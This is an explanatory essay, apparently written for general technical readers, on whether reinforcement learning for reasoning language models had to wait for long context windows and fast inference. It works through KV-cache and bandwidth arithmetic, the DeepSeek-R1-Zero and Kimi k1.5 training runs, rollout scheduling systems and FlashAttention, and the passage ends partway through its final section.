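# Did reasoning reinforcement learning have to wait for long context windows and fast inference?

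## What reasoning RL demands of hardware and software

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, at length before it gives an answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Developers make these models with reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning in which a system becomes more likely to repeat attempts that earn a reward. In reasoning RL, each attempt is a written solution, which earns a reward if its final answer is correct.

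OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model trained with RL, in September 2024. RL and large language models had both existed for years by then. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had shown what RL could do in 2016, and OpenAI published the large language model GPT-3 in 2020. Infrastructure is an obvious possible explanation for the four-year gap after GPT-3, because many of the tools that reasoning RL now uses arrived during it. FlashAttention (2022) is a faster way of computing the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, and vLLM (2023) is a program that generates text for many requests at once. New model designs also stored less data per token, and context windows, which limit the combined length of prompt and response, grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000.

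The timing alone is weak evidence that reasoning RL had to wait for long context windows and fast inference. They could have made it possible, made it faster or cheaper, or just been available when someone tried it. To tell which, we need to know what load the training puts on a machine, and two short formulas describe much of that load.

### One training step

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 86 works on the efficiency of reasoning RL and describes the training loop stage by stage. Each step begins with a batch of problems. The current version of the model writes several responses to each problem, picking tokens partly at random so that the responses differ. Each complete response is called a rollout. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 16 rollouts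 per problem, according to the Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs* (2026) by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1. At that rate, a batch of 100 problems would produce 1,600 rollouts. If each rollout were 5,000 tokens long, the model would have to write eight million tokens before learning from any of them.

Next a checker compares each final answer with the known one and awards, in the simplest case, 1 or 0. The trainer turns these rewards into advantages, numbers that set how strongly each rollout pushes on the model. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind R1-Zero, the advantage depends on how a rollout did against the others for the same problem:

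advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

If 4 of 16 responses are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the right responses more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group even though generating it took its full share of time.

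Finally, the trainer copies the new weights (the model's learned numbers) into the program that generates responses, and the loop starts again. The old rollouts are now out of date because they came from a model with different weights. To save time, some systems let the generator run ahead on slightly old weights, which means the trainer learns from stale data. The generator and trainer are also usually separate programs, and Gholipour and colleagues point out that the two can assign different probabilities to the same tokens even with identical weights, which distorts the update.

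When the stages of a training step run strictly one after another, generating responses takes roughly 70%, 85% or, for long outputs, over 90% of the step, according to measurements collected in the survey. In the survey's own test, generation took 49% with shorter responses typical of commercial use, and 58% in a variant with long chains of thought. The update cannot start until the slowest responses finish, so they limit how quickly each step can run.

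Pretraining, the earlier phase in which a model learns from a fixed body of text, does not require the model to generate text. So a laboratory that could pretrain GPT-3 in 2020 could not necessarily generate text quickly, which is mostly what reasoning RL needs.

### Prefill and decode

When a language model receives a prompt, all the tokens are already available, so the GPU (the graphics chip that runs the model) can process them together in one parallel pass, called prefill. Generating the response, called decoding, takes one full pass per token because each token depends on the ones before it. A 5,000-token response therefore takes about 5,000 passes in a row. Once the response is finished, the trainer can process all its tokens in parallel, as in prefill, so training on a response is faster than generating it.

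A developer can avoid only part of the wait by having the model write many short responses in parallel, because some of what a long chain of thought provides has to come in sequence. Brown calls chain of thought "inherently serial" and warns that the delay eventually becomes a bottleneck, but he also says the parallel alternatives use computing power less efficiently. His example is Minerva, a Google model for mathematics from 2022. Taking the most common answer among many samples raised its score on the MATH benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, and the gains levelled off before 100 samples.

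Decoding would be far slower still without the KV cache. In each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token, two lists of numbers it uses to find and retrieve information from that token when processing later ones. These do not change once computed, so the model can store them in the cache. Without it, the model would have to process the whole text again for each new token. A 1,000-token response would then take about 500,000 token computations instead of 1,000, not counting the prompt.

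The lack of a KV cache did not hold back reasoning RL in 2020, because OpenAI's code for GPT-2, its 2019 language model, already had one. In the copy on DagsHub, a code-hosting site, one function sets out the exact shape of the stored "past". OpenAI was still considering releasing the larger GPT-2 models when it wrote the accompanying notes, so the notes date from before the end of 2019. An early version of GPT-2 from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, also joins the stored keys and values to those of the new token.

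### How much memory a token takes

The cache has a price in memory, and the shape in the GPT-2 code gives it directly. For each response the code stores two items (key and value) for every layer, every attention head and every token, and each item is as long as the head size. Attention heads are the parallel units within a layer that each compare tokens in their own way. Hence:

KV cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

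GPT-2 XL, the largest version, has 48 layers and 25 heads of size 64. In the common 16-bit format, each number takes two bytes, so the key-value cache needs 2 × 48 × 25 × 64 × 2 = 307,200 bytes per token. A response that fills GPT-2's context window of 1,024 tokens therefore needs about 315 MB. The model's 1.56 billion weights take 3.1 GB, about as much memory as the caches for ten full responses.

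### The bandwidth ceiling

Speed depends on the same quantities. To produce one more token, the GPU has to read all the weights from its main memory, and the cache of every response in the batch as well. The rate at which it can read is its memory bandwidth, which sets a limit:

decoding steps per second ≤ memory bandwidth / (weight bytes + live cache bytes)

The V100, Nvidia's standard data-centre GPU before 2020, reads about 900 GB a second from memory and holds 32 GB in its larger version. When it generates a single response from GPT-2 XL, reading the weights takes about 3.5 milliseconds for each token. The arithmetic would take about 0.025 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate, so the arithmetic units sit idle nearly all the time. Decoding many responses at once makes better use of them, because each reading of the weights then produces one token for every response in the batch.

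The following figures come from the formula and assume every response has reached its full 1,024 tokens, when the cache is largest.

| Responses in the batch | Live cache | Steps per second, at most | Tokens per second, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 GB | 262 | 262 |
| 8 | 2.5 GB | 160 | 1,280 |
| 32 | 10.1 GB | 68 | 2,180 |
| 90 | 28.3 GB | 29 | 2,580 |

Throughput rises about tenfold from the first row to the last, where the weights and caches fill the GPU's memory and leave no room for more responses. The gains shrink well before that because the responses share the weights but each needs its own cache. At 32 responses, the GPU already spends three quarters of its memory-reading time on the caches.

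Long responses take more time both because they have more tokens and because the GPU writes each token more slowly. If the 90 responses had only 100 tokens each, the ceiling would be about 13,800 tokens a second, more than five times higher. If a model of the same shape could write 10,000 tokens, one response would carry about 3.1 GB of cache and nine would fill the card. The ceiling for all nine together would then be about 260 tokens a second, no better than for one response of ordinary length on its own.

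Real systems run below this ceiling. Software adds delays between steps, and arithmetic can become the limit with large batches of short responses. But the formula is still an upper bound for any chip and any model of this type, so we can use it to compare a 2020 machine with a 2024 machine.

### Three explanations for the delay

One hypothesis is that infrastructure was a barrier, and nobody could have run reasoning RL at a useful scale before the new tools came. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, two of o1's makers come close to this claim without asserting it. Lightman says that academics who join OpenAI used to be surprised at how many of the problems are engineering problems, and that running new algorithms on brand-new systems at unheard-of scale is really hard. Brown adds that it took years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4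 even though the recipe of more data and more GPUs was plain. Both describe how much work was involved, but neither names a tool that o1 could not have existed without. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes new bottlenecks across the infrastructure stack, but it is discussing how to scale RL beyond its current level.

The two formulas only partly support the barrier view. They contain no threshold below which decoding fails; tokens per second fall smoothly with an older chip or a longer response. The hard limits are that the weights and the cache of at least one response must fit in memory, on one GPU or across several, and that the response must fit in the model's context window. GPT-2's context window alone ruled out a 5,000-token solution.

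A milder view is that the tools only made research faster and cheaper. That could still account for years of delay, since a team that waits a month for each result tries fewer things than one that waits a day. In a June 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown said that experiments become easier to iterate on as models become faster. He also recalled that OpenAI had less computing power in 2023 than it has now, and that whatever it gave to reasoning had to come from other projects, which made some people unhappy. Giving computing power to reasoning is easier to justify when generation is cheap.

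Reasoning RL was not very expensive, at least once the method was known. Epoch AI reports an estimate that the RL behind DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens and cost about $1 million. A large laboratory could still have paid for it if older tools had made it ten times as expensive, but it is less clear whether one would have spent that much on an unproven idea.

The remaining explanation is chiefly about the base model, the model after pretraining and before any RL, rather than infrastructure. In the Latent Space interview, Brown argues that a pretrained model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps it, and that reasoning on top of GPT-2 would have gained almost nothing. He says that people tried chain of thought on really small models and saw no benefit, while bigger models did improve, though he concedes that he has not made the measurements needed to define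 the effect clearly.

The podcast's hosts go further in their notes, suggesting that reasoning models could only have come after GPT-4, though they mark this hypothesis as untested. Brown says in the same interview that reasoning models could have come earlier. He also disagrees with one host's suggestion that smarter base models and better data might fully explain the advance. He says that progress was gradual, that he found the signs conclusive around October or November 2023, and that OpenAI then recognised what it had and invested heavily.

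RL researchers were also focused on other goals for part of this time. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, a transcript of a 2026 conversation, Brown says that from about 2017 to 2021 the dominant aim in RL research was to learn from scratch, without human data, which is close to the opposite of starting from a pretrained language model. He told Sequoia Capital that many researchers lost faith in RL altogether after GPT-3 succeeded without deep RL. But Brown also says that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and others there were already working on RL for language models, with some success, when he and Sutskever discussed the subject in late 2021.

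Game-playing programs that "think" before they act are much older than o1, which can make the delay look longer than it was. AlphaGo took about 30 seconds over a move and, by Brown's account to Sequoia Capital, was noticeably worse than top humans if it had to answer at once. These programs did not always need a large machine. Brown's own poker program Pluribus needed far less computing power than its predecessor Libratus, which had used about 15 million core hours, as Fortune (2019) reported. But each program searched in a way that suited its game, and AlphaGo's tree search does not work in poker. Their early dates therefore do not show when a language model could have learned to reason. As late as February 2023, in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Brown called the general use of extra computation at answering time "a big open question".

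For language models, a weak base model and slow generation make each other worse. In GRPO, when every response in a group fails, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 responses contains at least one success about 15% of the time. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 625 contains a success. A developer can choose easier problems or pay for more rollouts, but how many rollouts they can afford depends on what a token costs to generate.

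## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5: what known training runs generated

R1-Zero is a better guide than o1 to what reasoning RL required of hardware at the time, because DeepSeek has published most of the numbers for R1-Zero's training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), while OpenAI has not published the size of o1's.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, with GRPO for 10,400 steps. In each step the model learned from 512 responses, 16 to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. DeepSeek capped responses at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then raised the cap to 65,536. The run used 512 H800 GPUs, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours.

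### How many tokens R1-Zero wrote

DeepSeek plots the average response length over the run, but the total number of tokens has to be estimated. If every response had reached its length cap, the model would have written 211 billion tokens. The real total must be far lower, because DeepSeek describes chains of thought of hundreds to thousands of tokens.

Solutions that DeepSeek later collected from a partly trained R1 averaged 6,094 tokens in mathematics and 7,436 in code, which gives a rough idea of typical length. DeepSeek kept only correct and readable solutions, which may have removed some of the longest. If R1-Zero's responses averaged between 4,000 and 12,000 tokens over the whole run, the model generated between 21 and 64 billion tokens.

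The estimate of 2 trillion tokens that Epoch AI reported for the RL behind R1 is at least nine times too high for R1-Zero alone, for which the ceiling is 211 billion. The estimate may also cover the further RL that turned the base model into R1 itself.

Averaged over the whole run, including the time spent on training, 21 to 64 billion tokens is 58 to 175 tokens a second per GPU. The speed required for a single response was probably harder to reach. DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 responses at a time, split them into 16 batches of 512, and updated the weights after each batch. The 10,400 steps therefore took only 650 rounds of generation, and each round lasted about 18 minutes on average, including the updates. To finish a response within 18 minutes, the model had to write at least 30 tokens a second if the response was 32,768 tokens long, and 60 if it was 65,536. The second figure would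 be lower if the late rounds ran longer than average, as they may have. Adding GPUs to write more responses in parallel would not have made any single response faster.

Because its rounds were large, even this run learned from slightly stale data. By the sixteenth batch of a round, the responses came from weights fifteen updates old. Rounds of this duration seem ordinary for reasoning RL. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites 15 to 20 minutes for one round of generation with a leading model of 32 billion weights.

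### The jump at step 8,200

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer among 16 attempts. Accuracy and response length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the cap on response length, and DeepSeek attributes the jump to the new cap.

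Part of the jump may have come from letting more responses finish. A response that hits the cap stops before it reaches a final answer and gets no accuracy reward, so a higher cap immediately turns some failures into successes. It also changes what the model learns, because long attempts no longer count as failures. A single run cannot separate the two effects. Either way, 32,768 tokens had become too few by step 8,200. But 79% of the training had already happened under the lower cap, so the jump is evidence that a tight limit lowers accuracy, but it doesn't show that learning stops without a longer one.

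### What the run used, and what it needed

DeepSeek describes its training infrastructure in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It ran many copies of vLLM to generate the responses. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, and uses 37 billion of the 671 billion weights. DeepSeek used expert parallelism, spreading the experts over several machines so that each GPU had fewer weights to read, and made extra copies of the busiest experts. V3's latent attention also kept the KV cache small.

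Checking answers can be slow, especially when it means running code, so the system checked them while generation was still under way. When a phase ended, the system moved that phase's models from GPU memory to ordinary memory or disk and loaded the models for the next phase. This let the same GPUs alternate between generating and training.

DeepSeek used speculative decoding to shorten the wait for the longest responses. A method that needs little compute guesses the next few tokens, and the full model checks the guesses in one parallel pass, much as it processes a prompt. It keeps the guesses that come before the first one that fails. Checking four tokens takes little longer than generating one because memory bandwidth limits decoding. The test for accepting a guess leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so the method does not alter the training data.

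DeepSeek had trained V3 with an extra component, called multi-token prediction, that predicts tokens beyond the next one. V3 could use these predictions as its own guesses, a technique called self-speculative decoding. If each pass yielded two tokens on average, a 32,768-token response would take about 16,400 passes, half as many as at one token per pass.

R1-Zero used these tools but may not have needed them all. The only ablation (a test with one ingredient removed) that the supplement lists concerns a reward for keeping to one language, so DeepSeek doesn't report how much more time or hardware the run would have needed on plainer software. Expert parallelism helps with the size of the base model, V3, which takes 671 GB at one byte per weight, more than eight H800s can hold. A developer with a smaller model could do without it. Offloading saves the price of a second set of GPUs, and speculative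 decoding saves time.

GRPO also uses less memory and computation than proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017 that usually trains a second model of similar size to predict rewards. When DeepSeek compared the two on a model with 16 billion weights, PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting but came close to GRPO after tuning.

DeepSeek does report that slowness held RL back on software engineering tasks. Evaluating a solution took so long that the company did little large-scale RL on these tasks, and R1 improved little over V3 on them. The training was possible, but slow enough that DeepSeek left most of it for a later version. Slow generation could have discouraged an earlier laboratory in the same way.

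### Kimi k1.5 and partial rollouts

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, presented its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in January 2025, the same month DeepSeek released R1. Moonshot ran RL with responses of up to 128,000 tokens, about twice R1-Zero's final cap, and named long context as a key ingredient. It reported that accuracy and response length rose together during training and that results kept improving as the context grew.

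At 30 tokens a second, a response of 128,000 tokens takes 71 minutes. Moonshot used partial rollouts to keep such a response from holding up a whole training step. Each response has a token limit per step. If it reaches the limit unfinished, the system saves the text and goes ahead with the update. In a later step, the model reads the saved text in one parallel pass and continues from there. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, for instance, the longest response would be spread over eight steps, and no step would wait more than nine minutes for it.

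The drawback of partial rollouts is that different parts of one response come from different versions of the model. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off in Kimi K2, a later Moonshot model. A small budget means that old weights generate much of the text, while a large one saves little time. DeepSeek's supplement does not list partial rollouts among its rollout techniques, so they do not seem necessary at R1-Zero's response lengths.

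Moonshot's finding about length and accuracy matches DeepSeek's, but a model can write more without reasoning better. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 sometimes overthinks simple questions. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case from training small models with ordinary, uninterrupted rollouts. Late in several runs, responses suddenly grew until all of them hit the length cap, and rewards and test scores fell. A long context window allows longer reasoning, but training also has to make use of the extra length.

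### Where the time goes

Several groups have measured how much of a training step generation takes on current systems. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2026) timed three production workloads, including one for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights. A study by He and colleagues trained 32-billion-weight models on mathematics and code. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) used its successor, Qwen3-14B.

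| Study | Model and task | Response length in tokens | Share of time spent generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-72B | mean 7,615 | 63% |
| Qin and colleagues | Moonlight | mean 22,386 | 84% |
| Qin and colleagues | Kimi K2 | mean 38,959 | 87% |
| He and colleagues | 32B, code | cap 16K | 84% |
| He and colleagues | 32B, mathematics | cap 16K | 91% |
| He and colleagues | 32B | cap 32K or more | over 95% |
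| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, code | cap 16K | 66% |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | cap 16K | 72% |
| Gholipour and colleagues (*TAILROLL*) | Qwen3-14B, mathematics | cap 8K | 66% |

The shares vary mainly because response lengths vary, and a longer response adds more time to generation than to the update. The cap alone is a poor guide to actual length. He et al. and Gao et al. both capped responses at about 16,000 tokens, yet their shares differ by around 20 percentage points. In one of He et al.'s mathematics runs, the mean response grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens within 320 steps, while three quarters of the responses in Gao et al.'s runs ended within about 1,100 tokens.

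Short responses also explain most of the gap between these figures and the 49% to 58% in the survey by Gholipour and colleagues. The survey lists other influences, including model size, the number of responses per problem and the time it takes to check them. In Gao and colleagues' test, for example, checking took 13% of the time for code and 5% for mathematics.

If generation were ten times slower and everything else stayed the same, a step that spends half its time generating would take 5.5 times as long, and one that spends 87% of its time generating would take 8.8 times as long. The step's slowdown grows with response length but never exceeds the slowdown in generation, provided that the model and its cache still fit in memory.

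### The long tail

GPUs that finish generating early sit idle until the few very long responses, known as the long tail, are done. In Gao and colleagues' batches, the longest response was 25 to 32 times the length of the median one. In a study by He and colleagues, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. Qin and colleagues found that the long tail accounted for nearly half of the generation phase for Qwen2-VL-72B.

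Memory makes the problem worse. A long response's KV cache may grow from a few hundred megabytes to tens of gigabytes, according to Qin and colleagues. If the system starts many responses at once, their caches outgrow the GPU's memory, and it has to evict some and recompute them later. If it starts only a few, much of the memory stays empty in the early minutes.

*TAILROLL* expresses the limit as a formula, in which an engine is one running copy of the model:

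generation time ≥ max(total work / number of engines, time for the longest response)

Suppose four engines have 400 seconds of work between them, and one response takes 150 seconds. Sharing the work perfectly would give each engine 100 seconds, but the phase would still last 150, and a third of the engines' time would be idle. Gholipour and colleagues found that the longest response set the limit in every workload they tested, and the typical step ended within 1.4% of that limit. A scheduler given every response's length in advance finished within 0.2% of the ordinary one's time. Once a step reaches the limit, sharing the work better cannot shorten it, so the longest response has to be generated faster or cut off.

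A low cap on response length cuts off the longest responses. In the *TAILROLL* mathematics workload, which had a cap of about 8,000 tokens, the response at the 99th percentile was only 1.6 times as long as the median. In the other workloads it was roughly 10 to 37 times as long. The short context windows of 2020 would have had the same effect as a low cap.

### What better scheduling gains

*APRIL* builds on partial rollouts. In tests, Zhou and colleagues asked for 512 responses when they needed 256, stopped as soon as 256 were complete, and saved the rest for the next step. On Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, this raised throughput by 22.5% on average and 49.5% at best.

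*Seer* gets larger gains without carrying unfinished responses over to later updates. It splits responses into chunks and can move them between machines through a shared pool of KV cache. Responses to the same problem tend to have similar lengths, so the system uses one early response to estimate how long the others will be, and starts the problems with the longest expected responses first. Similarities between responses also help with speculative decoding. Each pass of the model yielded 2.53 tokens on average when the system could copy guesses from 15 other responses to the problem, compared with 1.70 when it could copy only from the response's own text. On 256 H800 GPUs, Qin and colleagues report 44% to 104% more throughput than a well-optimised synchronous system, and 72% to 94% less time lost to the tail.

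*TAILROLL* moves responses between engines while the model is still writing them. Once enough responses to a problem are complete, it may also stop a very long one, which the trainer then leaves out of the update. This cut generation time by 24% to 34%, and on training with long chains of thought it shortened the whole training step by 21% to 22%. Rewards stayed comparable over 300 steps, but stopping long responses could still bias a model towards short reasoning over a longer run.

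Gao and colleagues postpone problems with very long responses and run them together in occasional long rounds, which made training 2.0 to 2.6 times as fast as with veRL, a widely used open system. He and colleagues take guesses for speculative decoding from the model's earlier responses to the same problem, because 75% to 95% of those tokens recur. They report speeds up to 2.6 times those of existing methods.

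All these gains come on top of modern GPUs and fast generation software, and the largest is a factor of about 2.6. DeepSeek released R1 before any of these five groups had published its system, so reasoning RL at R1-Zero's scale did not depend on those systems. But a twofold gain lets a laboratory with a fixed budget do two runs instead of one.

### Training on stale responses

Developers can also avoid making the trainer wait by training asynchronously, which means the trainer uses whatever responses are ready, including some generated with older weights. How much this matters is disputed.

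Qin and colleagues argue that asynchronous training can lower the model's final quality and makes errors harder to trace. They also point out that early batches are biased toward short responses, which finish first. Gao and colleagues warn of lower accuracy and less stable training. Both groups build synchronous systems, so they have reason to stress the faults of the alternative. He and colleagues, whose own system trains on responses one step old, consider that delay harmless but object to training on responses many steps old.

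*APRIL* provides some contrary evidence. About 40% of the tokens in a typical step came from interrupted responses that older weights had begun, and some responses spanned as many as five versions of the model. Accuracy was still 2.1 percentage points higher on average than with ordinary rollouts, although individual results ranged from 1.6 points lower to 12.8 points higher. With APRIL, Zhou and colleagues never saw the sudden growth in length that had spoiled several of their ordinary runs, and they suggest that slightly stale data may help prevent it. Their models were small and they tested only on AIME, so the result may not carry over to a model the size of R1-Zero.

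Asynchronous training reduces the trainer's waiting but doesn't eliminate idle time on the GPUs that generate responses. *TAILROLL* reports that the idle share of those GPUs rose from 17% to 27% when responses were allowed to be up to two updates old. The system admitted more responses at once to keep the trainer supplied, and the extra ones queued on engines that were already busy.

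## FlashAttention: long sequences without storing the full attention matrix

Late in its training, R1-Zero learned from responses of up to 65,536 tokens. With the standard software of 2020, the memory a trainer needed to process a response in parallel grew with the square of the response's length. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) presented an algorithm that computes the same result with memory that grows only in proportion to length.

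### Why standard attention was slow

In attention, each token has a query as well as the key and value that go into the KV cache. An attention head multiplies every query by every key, which gives a score for each pair of tokens. A function called softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head uses the weights to average the values. For N tokens and a head size of d:

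scores S = QKᵀ / √d, an N × N matrix

weights P = softmax(S), row by row

output O = PV, an N × d matrix

One attention head has about a million scores at 1,024 tokens, GPT-2's full context window. At 32,768 tokens it has more than a billion, which take up 2.1 GB in 16-bit format. Every head in every layer has its own matrix of scores.

Standard code writes S to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to apply softmax, writes P, and reads P back to multiply it by the values. An A100, the data-centre GPU that Nvidia launched in 2020, reads its main memory at 1.5 to 2 TB a second. Each of its 108 processors has 192 KB of on-chip memory, which is about ten times as fast but far too small for the matrix.

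Dao and colleagues timed attention with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium on a batch of 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. With standard code, a forward and backward pass took 41.7 milliseconds and moved 40.3 GB to and from main memory. At 1.5 TB a second, moving that data alone would take about 27 milliseconds.

### Tiles and a running softmax

FlashAttention splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in on-chip memory. With 100 KB of on-chip memory and heads of size 64, a block covers about 200 keys and 64 queries, so a processor handles about 12,800 scores at a time. It computes the scores, applies softmax and multiplies by the values, all in on-chip memory. It writes only the output and two running numbers per query back to main memory.

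Softmax makes this difficult because each weight depends on the whole row:

weight of score xᵢ = e^(xᵢ − m) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ − m), where m is the largest score in the row

Subtracting m stops the exponentials from growing too large for the number format. But m and the sum depend on blocks that the processor has not loaded yet. FlashAttention therefore keeps the largest score and the sum so far, and rescales the earlier results whenever a later block contains a larger score.

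Suppose one query has the scores 2, 1, 4 and 2, the matching values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each block holds two tokens.

| Step | Largest score | Sum of exponentials | Weighted total of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (scores 2 and 1) | 2 | 1 + 0.368 = 1.368 | 10 + 0.368 × 20 = 17.36 |
| Block 1 rescaled by e^(2 − 4) = 0.135 | 4 | 0.185 | 2.35 |
| Block 2 (scores 4 and 2) | 4 | 1 + 0.135 = 1.135 | 30 + 0.135 × 40 = 35.41 |
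| Both blocks | 4 | 1.320 | 37.76 |

The output is 37.76 / 1.320 = 28.6. An ordinary softmax over all four scores gives the weights 0.102, 0.038, 0.757 and 0.102, which produce the same output because the method is exact apart from rounding.

Training also needs the attention weights P in the backward pass, which works out how to change the model. Standard code keeps P in memory until then. FlashAttention keeps only the output and the running numbers, and rebuilds P tile by tile on the chip. Rebuilding P added 13% to the arithmetic in the GPT-2 medium test, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

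Whole training runs sped up less, because attention is only part of the work. With FlashAttention, GPT-2 small took 2.7 days to train on eight A100s, compared with 4.7 days using Nvidia's Megatron-LM code and 9.5 using Hugging Face's. Training with a context window of 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024 took 3.6 days, which was still faster than Megatron-LM with the shorter window.

The memory results matter more for long responses. In a test of attention alone, with 16 sequences and 8 heads, standard code used 17 GB at 4,096 tokens, while FlashAttention used 0.84 GB. At 8,192 tokens the standard code ran out of memory on a 40 GB A100, but FlashAttention reached 65,536 tokens with 13.4 GB. On short sequences, FlashAttention ran between 4% slower and 8% faster than the best existing code, an Nvidia routine that handled up to 512 tokens.

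### The memory a training update needs

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for activations, the intermediate results that a forward pass leaves behind for the backward pass. With standard attention and 16-bit numbers, each layer needs about

s · b · h · (34 + 5 · a · s / h) bytes

where s is the number of tokens, b the number of sequences in the pass, h the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) and a the number of heads. The 34 covers everything that grows in proportion to length. The other term multiplies out to 5 · a · b · s², or five bytes for every score in every head.

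GPT-3 has 96 heads and a width of 12,288. For one sequence of 2,048 tokens, the attention term is 80, so a layer needs 2,048 × 12,288 × 114 bytes, or 2.9 GB, of memory. At 32,768 tokens, 16 times as many, the term is 1,280 and the layer needs 529 GB, 184 times as much. Without the attention term, which FlashAttention removes, the layer would need about 14 GB.

Three of the five bytes come from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off some weights during training. Without dropout, the layer would still need more than 200 GB.

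At 14 GB per layer, GPT-3's 96 layers would produce 1.3 TB of activations for one 32,768-token response, about as much as sixteen of the largest A100s can hold. Even with FlashAttention, a developer would have needed other ways to save memory to train a model of this size on such responses.

### Later versions

The 2022 code ran on Nvidia's Turing and Ampere GPUs, which include the A100 but not the older V100. Version 2, from 2023, improved how the GPU divides the work among its processors, according to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). Version 3 targeted the H100. It overlapped different operations and gave groups of threads separate jobs. It did not run on the next generation, Blackwell, because Nvidia had replaced the matrix instructions it used, according to a PyTorch blog post.

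*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, March 2026) presented a version for Blackwell chips, whose matrix units are twice as fast as before. Zadouri and colleagues found that other parts of the chips, including on-chip memory bandwidth, had not sped up as much, so the algorithm had to be redesigned around these limits. Version 4 is still in beta, and the latest release listed in CERN's *Flash Attention 4* (2026) is the 32nd beta, dated 23 September 2026.

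FlashAttention is no longer always the fastest choice. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports 7.3% more throughput on average than FlashAttention version 4, in tests of up to 32,768 tokens. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), Nvidia's own cuDNN library was the fastest existing option in 92 of 124 Blackwell tests. The first version of FlashAttention had already removed the quadratic growth in memory, so later implementations compete on speed.

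### Why decoding gained little

FlashAttention speeds up passes that process many tokens at once. In reasoning RL, these passes are the training update and prefill, including the rereading of saved text in partial rollouts. It speeds up decoding much less, and decoding takes up most of a training step.

With a KV cache, each decoding pass has one query per response, so a head computes a single row of scores instead of a square matrix. At 32,768 tokens, that row takes 66 KB. The same head's keys and values take 16.8 MB at a head size of 128, and the GPU has to read them however it computes attention. Standard code writes and rereads the row at each stage, which adds less than 2% to that memory traffic.

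The first two versions of FlashAttention could leave most of the GPU idle during decoding. They split work across the sequences in a batch and across blocks of queries, but decoding has only one query per sequence. *Flash-Decoding for long-context inference* (Dao, Haziza and colleagues, 2023) reports that FlashAttention uses less than 1% of an A100 when the batch has a single sequence. Ordinary matrix operations occupied the whole GPU, though they wasted time writing intermediate results.

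Flash-Decoding divides the cached keys and values into chunks and assigns them to different processors. Each processor computes attention between the one query and its own chunk, and saves the logarithm of the chunk's sum of exponentials. A short final step rescales the partial outputs using these logarithms and adds them together, as the worked example did with its two blocks.

With CodeLlama-34B and one sequence at a time, all the methods ran at similar speeds on short prompts. As the text grew towards 64,000 tokens, Flash-Decoding became up to eight times as fast as the alternatives. This could help when only a few long responses are still being generated. A large batch should gain less because it already has enough sequences to keep the processors busy.

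Flash-Decoding brings generation speed closer to the limit set by memory bandwidth, but doesn't raise that limit. *Faster Than Flash* (ICML 2026) reports that moving cached data is still the bottleneck for long texts, and proposes reading only the parts of the cache that seem relevant.

### Training on 32,768 tokens without FlashAttention

*Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018), by Milakov and Gimelshein of Nvidia, had already described the running maximum and sum that let FlashAttention process a row in pieces. Their method cut the memory accesses for each score from four to three and made softmax up to 1.3 times as fast. On its own, it would not have made a 32,768-token update fit in memory, because it still read its scores from main memory.

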